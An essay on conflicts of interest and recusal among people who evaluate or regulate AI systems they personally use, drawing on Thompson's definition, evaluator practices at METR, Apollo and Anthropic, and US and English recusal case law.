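# Recusal and conflicts of interest among people who oversee AI they personally use

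## What a conflict of interest is, and how people who oversee AI acquire one

A conflict of interest arises when someone who must judge a matter impartially also stands to gain or lose from the result. Judges, doctors, auditors and civil servants have long worked under rules about such conflicts. People who check artificial intelligence (AI) systems face an unusual form of this problem, because many of them use the systems they check. An evaluator may write code with the model she is testing, a regulator may draft letters with it, and the developer may provide the account for free. An overseer here is anyone whose judgment serves as a check on an AI system or its developer. A stake is anything the overseer stands to gain or lose from what happens to that system or company, including money, access, convenience, reputation and attachment.

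### The definition

Much of the modern discussion starts from a 1993 account by Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard. His *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) restates it with three elements. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include financial gain, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and family. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. For an overseer of AI, the primary interest is an accurate verdict on what a system can do and how safe it is.

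Most secondary interests are legitimate, and Thompson objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. He also distinguishes conflicts of interest from clashes between two primary interests. For example, an evaluator who discovers that a model gives useful help with a weapon has to weigh the public's claim to know against the danger of publishing. This is an ethical dilemma because neither value has priority in advance. In a conflict of interest, everyone agrees that the primary interest should take priority, but the secondary interest may outweigh it.

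A conflict of interest is a situation, so saying that someone has one does not accuse them of wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's lawsuit even if she would rule fairly. People who are told they have a conflict often answer that money would never sway them, and Thompson replies that the rules exist so that nobody has to test such assurances one by one. Investigating motives would intrude on private lives and seldom give a reliable answer, since professionals usually weigh many considerations and do not always know what influenced their decisions. Asking the public to judge the finding and ignore the finances works little better, because most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may manage to do so only after the damage is done.

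Thompson and his Harvard colleague Archon Fung later applied the argument to government. As Harsha recounts in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, they cite allies of Donald Trump, who said his integrity made it harmless to mix business and office, and Hillary Clinton, who answered criticism of her family's foundation by saying she had always dealt honestly. Fung and Thompson find neither defense sufficient, because officials may deceive themselves about their own motives. But they also warn against applying conflict rules too zealously, and mention an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, as do tens of millions of other Americans. Her case bears directly on AI products, which many millions of people use for ordinary work, and it shows how much depends on the meaning of "substantial" in Thompson's definition.

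### Actual bias, the risk of bias and the appearance of bias

Bias is actual when a stake has already distorted a judgment. It is potential when the circumstances make distortion more likely, whether or not it occurred, which is the condition Thompson's definition describes. It is apparent when a reasonable outsider who knows the public facts would suspect it.

Many codes tell professionals to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Thompson thinks this wording is a mistake. Every conflict is partly a matter of appearances, because the people who identify it cannot see into the decision maker's mind. Contrasting "apparent" with "actual" conflicts suggests that apparent ones are milder, or that no conflict exists until somebody has given in to it. He argues that giving in is a different offence, such as negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. A loose notion of appearance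 also lets uninformed critics accuse people who have acted properly. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medicine that builds on Thompson's work, repeats both objections. Appearances still matter to Thompson and the National Academies, because both count public confidence among the purposes of any policy on conflicts. They ask only that the suspicion come from a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts, under rules based on past experience.

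Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson measures by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Influence is more likely when the stake is larger relative to a person's income or an organisation's budget, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the professional has more discretion. The harm is greater when the primary interest matters more and the consequences are wider, and smaller when independent reviewers can check the decision.

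People who evaluate AI often have wide discretion and face weak review. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers must still take much of the interpretation on trust. Any stake an evaluator has in the developer's success therefore matters more here than in a benchmark test that anyone could rerun.

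### Recusal, disclosure and divestment

Professions that deal with conflicts of interest rely on three basic remedies. The first is recusal, in which the person withdraws from the decision, as when a conflicted judge steps aside and a colleague hears the case. The second is disclosure, in which the person still makes the decision but tells those who rely on their judgment about the stake. The third is divestment, in which the person also still makes the decision but gives up the stake, usually by selling shares.

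Thompson's remedies for a conflict of interest range from disclosure through management to prohibition. Management includes divestment, blind trusts, and lighter measures such as limiting a conflicted expert to the tasks only she can do or having an independent body oversee the work. Prohibition, which includes recusal, can be partial. For example, a researcher who holds the patent on a drug might be barred from leading its trial but still allowed to advise on the dose. Thompson considers disclosure often necessary but usually insufficient, and he warns that managing a conflict without sustained, independent oversight amounts to permitting it.

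These remedies work better for some stakes in AI than for others. An evaluator can sell shares in a developer or cancel a subscription to its product, but she will still have the skill she has built up with the product over two years and the habit of using it.

### Who oversees AI in late 2026

Most of the expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build the models (Fortune, August 2026). Their safety staff test new models before anyone outside sees them, and some hold equity in the company whose models they judge.

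Outside evaluators form a second group. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes three forms of external testing: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing of the model by subject experts. The last overlaps with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring some evaluators inside. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access its chief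 executive had pledged.

State bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. They are less separate from the evaluators than they may appear. METR partners with the AI Security Institute and receives funding from it, and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office under contract. If a stake biases an evaluator's judgment, that bias can therefore reach a regulator through the advice the regulator buys.

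Auditors will soon have a legal role. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits. Judges also oversee AI, since they hear copyright and injury claims against developers.

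Who will fill the new posts is still disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety and benchmarking groups as too close to the leading companies.

### Six kinds of stake

Conflict-of-interest rules usually focus on money. Thompson thinks this is because money is easier to measure and compare than other interests, not because it corrupts more. The National Academies add that drug and device companies influence people mainly through financial ties and cannot award scientific prizes. This second reason applies poorly to AI, because a developer decides which outsiders may examine an unreleased model, and an evaluator's scientific standing may depend on being one of them. Money is only one of six kinds of stake that an overseer of AI can have.

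Money is still the plainest source of conflict. Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid the company for red-teaming. In the same interview he called for a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". A firm can depend on its customers' money and still want a better arrangement. Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator now include holding no equity in the company being evaluated. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would also rule out any payment that depends on the findings.

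Free access is a subtler benefit. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to measure and bill model use. METR could hardly evaluate a model without running it, so tokens for testing are much like a laboratory's supply of samples. Tokens for research and engineering, however, support work that METR would otherwise have to pay for or leave undone. METR gives no figure for the tokens' value in that statement, so a reader cannot compare it with METR's budget, as Thompson's test of severity requires. The National Academies observe that even low-value gifts can help to create and sustain a relationship, and they count free lunches delivered weekly or monthly to a doctor's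 office as a reason for greater concern. A standing supply of tokens is similarly regular, though METR, unlike most of the doctors, discloses it publicly.

Someone who pays full price for a tool may still come to depend on it for daily work. In February, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in one month with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For each task, METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, then divided that estimate by the time the staff member had actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound because people choose tasks on which they expect the tool to help, and they would never have done some of those tasks without it. Even at the low end, though, these staff would lose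 real working time if Claude Code disappeared, and their employer evaluates the company that makes it.

People who depend on AI in this way may not be enthusiastic about it. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in the value of their work of any subgroup. METR suggests that its staff had in mind its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. This is some reassurance that people who depend on AI don't necessarily exaggerate its benefits. But the survey asked about usefulness, and someone can judge a tool's usefulness realistically and still be reluctant to see it withdrawn.

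Skill and reputation are a fourth kind of stake. A tester's expertise in one company's models loses value if the company fails, and people in a small field build their careers at the same few employers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a revolving door between evaluators, their funders and the industry. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had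 ended.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises that candour and argues that, by the standard for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluate what models can do. Both sides can therefore cite the same past job, either as evidence of expertise or as a sign of possible loyalty.

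Emotional attachment is the hardest stake to document, and the closest evidence is about software developers, not overseers. METR's February 2026 update on its productivity research describes an experiment with 57 experienced developers and more than 800 tasks. METR paid the developers $50 an hour and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. A larger share of developers than before did not want to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer who had joined an earlier round felt torn about returning: "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

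It is hard to tell from such remarks how much people liked the tool and how much they just found it convenient, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably kept some people away. Still, the users' preferences damaged the measurement, though nobody intended to mislead. The keenest users and the most suitable tasks dropped out of the sample, and METR concluded that its data gave only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown.

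The last kind of stake is reliance on the tool's own advice, and one minister left an unusually full record of it. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and the cabinet minister responsible for AI, told the website PoliticsHome that ChatGPT was "fantastically good" and could be "a very good tutor". That month his department received a freedom of information request for his entire ChatGPT history, which it refused. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the account mixed personal with official use, and separating the two would exceed the cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested a narrower request for official prompts and responses only, and answered one on 11 March.

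The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) consists mostly of minor requests. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and which of those had the most listeners. He also asked ChatGPT to define "digital inclusion", explain antimatter to a non-scientist and explain "quantum" succinctly. He came closer to policy when he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and proposed remedies that included public grants and subsidies, affordable AI products for small firms and collaborations with technology companies. A company that sells AI would welcome all of these measures, and ChatGPT, the product of such a company, had recommended them to the minister in charge. The records do not show whether Kyle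 acted on the answer.

A government spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* confirmed that Kyle used the technology and said that it did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely received from officials. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called one of the questions a "poorly considered prompt". Better prompting would not remove the concern about conflict of interest, which is that an official who learns about an industry from that industry's product may absorb its assumptions without noticing. Kyle could have answered most of his questions with a dictionary, so the concern rests on the single question about adoption.

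People who rely on an AI tool can also check its output. METR's analysis of its staff's transcripts used one OpenAI model to summarise the sessions and another to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR compared the estimates with 34 made by its own staff and found that they usually agreed to within a factor of two or three. The sample is small and the margin is wide, but the comparison gives readers some basis for deciding how far to trust the model's estimates.

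### Four positions

People who accept that overseers have such stakes still disagree about the remedy. Some think anyone with a stake in an AI system should withdraw from judging it. Others think ordinary use of a widely available product is harmless and should disqualify nobody. A third group would let most conflicted overseers keep working, provided that they disclose their stakes and someone independent manages the serious ones. A fourth group would focus less on individual overseers and instead change who pays them, who selects them and who grants them access.

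The choice between these views depends on whether a stake in a product, or daily use of it, distorts judgment, whether disclosure protects the people who rely on that judgment, and how much knowledge and skill oversight would lose if everyone with a stake stepped aside.

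## The case for removing overseers who have a stake

The simplest response to a conflict of interest is to give the decision to someone without one. People who favour recusal argue that a stake can distort the judgment of someone who is trying to be fair, and that outsiders cannot check whether it has. They also think that a fixed rule is easier to apply than an inquiry into each overseer's motives, and that the public is more likely to trust a verdict from someone with nothing to gain. Courts have had to consider all of these arguments because litigants have long complained about judges with an interest in the case.

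The legal rule that no one may be a judge in their own case was stated in a Roman imperial decree of 376 AD, and the jurist Edward Coke gave English law its own version in the 17th century. In an 1866 ruling, Mr Justice Blackburn said that any direct financial interest in the matter, "however small", disqualified a judge, and the Queen's Bench Division later approved that ruling in *Regina v Camborne Justices ex parte Pearce* (1954). But money was the only ground for disqualification under English common law, according to the law professor Geyh's *Judicial Disqualification* (2010). The law relied on a judge's oath to overcome friendship or dislike, but not the prospect of financial gain.

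### Why good character is not enough

The leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), concerned a very small stake. Pugh, the mayor of the Ohio village of North College Hill, also judged Prohibition cases. He tried Tumey without a jury for possessing liquor in another village, convicted him and fined him $100. Pugh received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Over about seven months, such payments added roughly $100 a month to his salary. The village also kept a share of the fines. When a majority of its voters petitioned against the arrangement, Pugh answered that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

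Ohio's lawyers argued that fees this small were unlikely to influence a judge. A Maryland court had earlier dismissed a similar worry on the ground that it presumed justices would break their oaths. Chief Justice Taft agreed that some mayors would not be swayed by $12, but he wrote that due process, or fair legal procedure, cannot depend on finding "men of the highest honor and the greatest self-sacrifice". A procedure denies due process if it "would offer a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to stop weighing the two sides evenly. Taft also considered Pugh's responsibility for the village's finances a reason to disqualify him, although the village's money did not go to him personally.

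The Court asked about the average judge, which made the actual judge's character irrelevant. The same reasoning suits rules for AI evaluators. An evaluator's friends may be sure that she would report a dangerous model even if her shares lost value, but the rule also has to work for people its writers have never met.

Taft limited when an interest disqualifies a judge. He considered a taxpayer's interest in a small fine paid to a large city too remote to matter, and he left kinship and personal bias mostly to legislatures. He also noted that Ohio had other judicial officers available who had no disqualifying interest.

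### What outsiders can and cannot see

Sixty years later, in *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a judge whose stake was a lawsuit of his own. Margaret Lavoie and her husband had sued the insurer Aetna after it offered to pay only $1,650 of her $3,028 hospital bill, and a jury awarded them $3.5 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court, which had never before upheld such an award above $100,000, upheld this one by five votes to four in an unsigned opinion by Justice Embry. During the eight or nine months he was writing it, Embry was pursuing a similar claim against another insurer, Blue Cross, which later paid him $30,000 to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had acted as "a judge in his own case" and set the decision aside. It said it did not have to decide whether his lawsuit had actually influenced him.

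Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion, pointed to testimony suggesting that the Alabama court had first voted against the Lavoies. Justice Embry began to write a dissent, at least one colleague changed sides, and the dissent became the opinion of the court. Perhaps the draft was simply persuasive, or perhaps Embry's own claim had shaped what he wrote. Because judges exchange such drafts in private, Blackmun wrote, a reviewing court may never learn what effect a biased member had. He would have disqualified Embry for taking part at all, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court majority based its ruling on the fact that Embry had cast the deciding vote and written the opinion.

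Blackmun's reasoning applies well to AI evaluation, which is usually the work of a team. A member who owns shares in the developer can influence which tests the team runs and which odd results it follows up before anyone signs the report. Recusal protects the result only if she stays out of the whole evaluation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) dealt with a judge who had examined his own motives and found nothing wrong with them. A jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on West Virginia's highest court. That was more than Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the verdict.

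Justice Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, did not question Benjamin's sincerity. But judges often find it hard to say why they decided as they did, and Kennedy thought that without objective rules there might be no protection against a judge who "simply misreads or misapprehends the real motives at work". He quoted James Madison, who wrote that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". The case for recusal needs only the bias, which Madison thought certain. Outsiders could not know Benjamin's motives, but they could find out how much Blankenship had spent, what share of the total it was and when he spent it. Kennedy based the ruling on those facts and required Benjamin to withdraw.

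None of these rulings shows that a stake changed a result. The Court expressly declined to decide that question in *Aetna* and *Caperton*, and in *Tumey* the possibility of temptation was enough. The judges placed the risk of a bias that nobody could measure on the person with the stake, who loses little by stepping aside. The cases also offer no data on how often a stake distorts judgment.

### Justice that people can see

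An English court had already gone further and removed an adviser it believed had done nothing wrong. The King's Bench Division described the events in *The King v. Sussex Justices, Ex parte McCarthy* (1924). In August 1923, McCarthy's motorcycle collided with one driven by a man named Whitworth. Whitworth's solicitors claimed damages, and the police separately prosecuted McCarthy for dangerous driving. The deputy clerk, a partner in the firm acting for Whitworth, went with the magistrates when they retired to consider their verdict, in case they needed legal advice.

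The magistrates convicted McCarthy and fined him £10. They later swore that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had scrupulously avoided mentioning the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but still quashed the conviction, because justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". He would have let the conviction stand only if McCarthy's side had known about the clerk's position and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

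The clerk had no vote, so he resembles an AI evaluator more closely than a judge does. Evaluators mostly advise, and a developer or regulator then decides. Mr Justice Lush thought it irrelevant whether the clerk had given any advice. He objected to the presence of an adviser whose other job made impartial advice impossible.

Recusal would also have been easy. The magistrates told the court that they would have adjourned and borrowed a clerk from a neighbouring division if McCarthy's solicitor had objected at the start. A regulator who loses her only specialist on an unreleased model may have nowhere to find a replacement.

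Hewart set a demanding standard when he said that nothing should create "even a suspicion" of improper interference. American legislation has moved closer to Thompson's test of the reasonable, informed observer.

### Fixed rules for judges and officials

In the United States, 28 U.S.C. § 455 sets out a general test and a list of fixed grounds for when federal judges must withdraw. Under § 455(a), a judge must withdraw from any proceeding in which her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Under § 455(b)(4), she must withdraw if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the case. The statute defines a financial interest as ownership "however small", so a single share is enough, as Geyh notes. She must keep track of her own holdings. The parties cannot waive the fixed grounds, but they can waive an objection based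 only on the general test once she has disclosed the facts.

Earlier versions left more to the judge's discretion. The 1948 text disqualified judges who had a "substantial interest" and let them decide whether a connection with a party made it improper to hear the case. In 1974 Congress introduced the general test, which depends on how the situation would look to a reasonable person.

The fixed rule is less harsh in practice than it sounds. It exempts mutual funds unless the judge helps manage them, so a judge whose pension fund owns some Microsoft shares can still hear a case against Microsoft. A judge who discovers a shareholding after doing substantial work on a case may sell it and continue, if the outcome could not substantially affect it. Geyh describes one case in which a prompt sale saved three years of the litigants' time. In another, a judge had unknowingly held a large stake in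 one side throughout a trial, and the appeals court ruled that selling it years later could not fix the problem.

An interest short of ownership or an active role in the company disqualifies a judge only if the outcome of the case could substantially affect that interest. On that basis, courts have let judges who were customers of a company hear cases about it.

Chief Justice Roberts explained the appeal of a fixed rule in his dissent from *Caperton*. He and three colleagues objected that a test based on the "probability of bias" would be impossible to apply consistently. He listed 40 questions that the test left open, including how much money is too much, how long a debt of gratitude lasts, and whether close friendship now counts. He expected a stream of accusations against judges, which he thought would damage public confidence more than an isolated failure to recuse. He did not object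 in this way to the old rule on direct financial interests, which he found relatively straightforward.

The corresponding rule for executive branch officials, 18 U.S.C. § 208 (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*), makes it a crime for an official to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Participation includes giving advice, making a recommendation or carrying out an investigation. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) adds that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on her finances, or on certain interests that the law treats as hers.

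Unlike a judge, an official can get permission to keep working on a matter despite a conflict of interest. Under the U.S. Code, she must first disclose the interest in full to the person responsible for her appointment, who may then decide in writing that it is not substantial enough to affect her work. Regulations also exempt some interests. Temporary government employees who serve as advisers can get a separate waiver if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys. These waivers protect the public less than the rule for judges does, because the person deciding may badly want the official's help. But they do require someone other than the official to decide, and to do so in advance.

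Under § 208, an official who owns shares in an AI developer could not advise on a government contract with that developer without a waiver or an exemption. If she owned no shares but relied on the developer's chatbot for most of her work, the statute would ordinarily let her advise, because such reliance is not a financial interest.

### Recusal in AI evaluation

Some AI evaluators have adopted a similar rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which Apollo considers them to have a financial interest. Apollo, which tests AI models for potentially catastrophic risks, also refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

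The published norm is less precise than § 455 because it sets no minimum holding and does not mention spouses or children, and it does not cover personal use. It also cannot deal with the interests of Apollo as a whole, which generally asks its clients for a market-rate fee. The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in 1972, as described in *Caperton*, when it overturned a conviction by a mayor who received no fee. He was responsible for the town's budget, which the fines from his court supported.

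People inside AI companies present a harder case. Anthropic requires its independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but employees who judge the safety of its models may hold a great deal. Employees and critics have argued about this in public. One critic asked a new employee, whose job concerns the character of the Claude models, why taking equity felt acceptable. The critic argued that, as a basic precaution, nobody in such a job should stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training or deployment is unsafe. Critics also expect the evidence of danger to be ambiguous, and they think even honourable people rationalise in such cases.

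A colleague who already held equity answered that it made very little difference. The colleague had pledged half of it to charity and could not remember thinking about its value while arguing internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. Friends, status and even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco seemed to the colleague to be much larger sources of bias. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the colleague agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to believe the self-assessment.

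Justice Benjamin defended himself in much the same way, and Kennedy's answer applies here too. The point about social surroundings is stronger and may well be true. But a company can stop giving equity to its risk assessors, and that bias may deserve attention first, even if it is smaller, because nobody knows how to remove the influence of their friends.

The new employee conceded more than the colleague did. The employee agreed that equity could bias a safety evaluation and could also make the best outcome for a shareholder different from the best outcome for the world. The employee still planned to accept it for now and reconsider later, for reasons that included financial security, family and the good that donations could do.

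Equity makes up a large part of pay at these companies, so a further worry was that some able researchers would choose to work on making models more capable if only safety staff had to refuse it. Another participant suggested that employees with equity may be more persuasive inside the company because they would share any loss they ask colleagues to accept.

The new employee also raised a fairly direct answer to the worry about recruitment, which is that companies could pay safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable with everyone else's. These employees would still fear for their salaries, and they would miss out if the company's value rose. But they would no longer lose a large sum by recommending a delay, so the change seems worthwhile for the few people whose assessments can hold up a release.

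### From ownership to heavy use

An evaluator who owns no shares in a developer may still use its product for most of the working day. The argument about unintended bias extends fairly easily to her. She would lose time and convenience if the developer had to withdraw the product, and she may be less aware of this stake than a shareholder who receives regular statements of his holdings.

An overseer who uses a product heavily has a less one-sided stake than a shareholder, who gains from almost any favourable verdict. She wants the product to stay available, but she also wants its faults found, because she has to work with them. If a rival product is nearly as good, she may lose little even from a ban. Her use is therefore a concern mainly when the verdict could restrict the product or remove it from the market, and much less so when she is measuring how well it solves mathematics problems.

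*Aetna* is a rough guide to telling a stake from ordinary experience. Embry had complained of trouble with insurance claims "for years and years". The Court said that many claimants probably felt the same, and it did not think this frustration disqualified him under the Constitution. It objected because his ruling increased the value of his own pending lawsuit. By analogy, liking or disliking a chatbot that millions of people use would not disqualify an evaluator, who would need to have something particular to gain from her own verdict.

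Use is harder for outsiders to observe than ownership. A company can tell from its logs how many hours an employee spent with a model, but not how badly she would manage without it. METR estimated that the time its own staff saved with Claude Code varied widely, so colleagues with the same tool may depend on it to very different degrees.

The argument for a fixed rule that is easy to apply hardly extends to personal use of a model. The words "however small" work for shares because evaluators don't need to own them and can usually sell them. The same rule for use would exclude nearly everyone competent to test a model, and the law allows a conflicted judge to sit when every possible judge has the same conflict. A threshold would avoid this result, but it would raise the kind of questions that worried Roberts, such as how many hours are too many and how long an evaluator must stop before she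 can return.

Free access is easier to regulate because the developer knows who receives it and what it would otherwise cost. If the developer could cut off access after an unfavorable evaluation, the access resembles the $12 that Mayor Pugh received only if he convicted the defendant. The resemblance is much weaker if the evaluator keeps her access whatever she finds, though she may still feel grateful.

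Concern for public trust only partly supports a rule that removes overseers for using the AI they oversee. A reasonable outsider who uses a chatbot would hardly suspect an evaluator for doing the same, but she might distrust one who had campaigned against the company. A rule that removed only enthusiasts would look no fairer to her than one that removed only declared opponents. In *Caperton*, one West Virginia justice stepped aside after photographs appeared of him on holiday with Blankenship, and another did so apparently because he had criticised Blankenship in public.

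The case for compulsory recusal is therefore strong when evaluators own shares in the developer or their pay depends on the verdict. When they use the developer's product, the case is persuasive only if they depend heavily on it, have no good substitute and are helping to decide whether the developer may go on selling it.

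## The case that ordinary use should not disqualify anyone

Judges buy electricity, gas and insurance from companies that appear in their courts, and nobody expects them to stop. People who think overseers should be free to use the AI products they judge make a similar argument about chatbots and coding tools. They say a customer's interest is too small to tempt anyone, too remote from any one verdict, and shared by too many people to set the overseer apart. American courts considered this argument in a series of disputes about judges and their utility bills.

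### The judge who might get a refund

Judge Craven gave the leading analysis in *In Re Virginia Electric and Power Company* (1976), writing for a federal appeals court. The_power company (VEPCO) had sued Sun Shipbuilding for $152 million over allegedly faulty pump supports at a nuclear power station. The trial judge, D. Dortch Warriner, bought his electricity from VEPCO. VEPCO had charged its customers extra to cover higher fuel costs and was claiming the same costs from Sun Shipbuilding as damages. If it won, it might have to repay its customers, including Warriner.

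An accounting firm reviewed Warriner's bills and estimated his possible refund at $70 to $100. He would get it only if VEPCO won the case, the court awarded the full amount, the defendants paid, and the state utility commission then ordered a refund. Even then, VEPCO might spread the payments over as long as 40 years.

Warriner raised the problem himself in a letter to the lawyers in May 1975. Sun Ship waited almost four months before asking him to step down, and also asked that no other VEPCO customer replace him. In November he refused, saying he could be completely impartial. In January he reversed himself in a written opinion, explaining that writing it had changed his mind.

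Warriner had asked himself five questions about his interest in the case. Four gave him no reason to recuse himself, because he thought the refund was so conditional, and so equally shared among VEPCO's customers, that no reasonable person would suspect him of bias. The last was whether he had "any other interest that could be substantially affected by the outcome", a phrase from the American Bar Association's code for judges and the newly amended § 455, the federal statute on disqualification. He reluctantly decided that he did. His reasoning also ruled out nearly every other federal judge in Virginia, and he complained that judges would have to play musical chairs.

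The appeals court disagreed with him in two steps. It first asked whether Warriner had a "financial interest", which means ownership, "however small". Craven compared him to a living person's heir, who may hope to inherit but owns nothing yet. No judgment in the lawsuit could give Warriner a right to a refund, because the state commission would still have to order one.

The court then turned to the phrase "any other interest". Craven reasoned that Congress must have meant it to include something less than ownership, so even the hope of a refund counted. But the words "however small" do not apply to such interests, and a judge who has one must consider how remote and how large it is. Craven was inclined to agree that $70 to $100 in cash was more than a trifle, but he thought a reasonable person would prefer a $2 betting ticket on the Kentucky Derby to Warriner's chance of collecting it.

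The court set the recusal aside and told Warriner to reconsider. He could still withdraw if he believed something would impair his judgment. The difficulty of replacing him clearly influenced the court, since he had spent a year on a case with 195,000 documents and had already issued 24 orders.

Craven did not exempt customers altogether. He quoted Professor Thode, the reporter for the Bar Association code, who wrote in a note that a judge's relationship with a utility as its customer should "at some point" disqualify the judge. Applying this to people who oversee AI means deciding where that point lies.

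### A benefit shared with the public

Four years later another appeals court considered a more direct benefit. Several plaintiffs had accused gas producers of fixing the price of natural gas sold in New Mexico, and one group of them sued on behalf of residential customers. Judge Bratton, like every other federal judge in the district, was a potential member of that group. He could leave it and give up any refund, but he would still pay less for gas if the plaintiffs won. He withdrew from the case, although he was sure he could be fair and all the parties agreed.

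Judge Logan (1980), in *In Re New Mexico Natural Gas Antitrust Litigation*, held that Judge Bratton had been wrong to think the law required him to recuse himself as a gas customer. The court had asked the parties how much a complete victory would save Bratton. One group said about $31 a year, another about $12, and a third said nobody could tell. Only some of New Mexico's gas came from the accused producers, suppliers averaged their rates across the state, and the state regulator might stop the saving from reaching customers.

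One share of stock would have disqualified Bratton at once, but Logan also gave two reasons for treating a widely shared benefit differently. Removing a judge who gains only as a member of the public does less for public confidence, and people believe that such a gain affects a judge's mind differently from a personal one. Disqualifying judges over shared benefits would also cause serious practical difficulties, since an antitrust case against a major oil company could lower the price of petrol for every judge in the country. State judges regularly reviewed the rates of companies that supplied their own homes, and Logan knew of no case suggesting they should step aside.

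He offered no evidence for the psychological claim. It is plausible, since a judge who saves $31 along with all his neighbours has little reason to feel indebted to anyone. But $31 is worth the same to him whether or not his neighbours get it too, and the argument would be much less reassuring if each of them saved $3,100. The small amount probably mattered as much to the result as the number of people who stood to receive it.

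In 1983, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana and neighbouring states, cancelled a rehearing before all its judges four days before the argument. Chief Judge Clark (1983) explained in *New Orleans Public Service Inc v. United Gas Pipe Line Company* that four judges had realised they paid bills to New Orleans Public Service and might therefore belong to a class of ratepayers that was trying to join the lawsuit. They stepped aside and asked the federal judiciary's ethics committee for advice.

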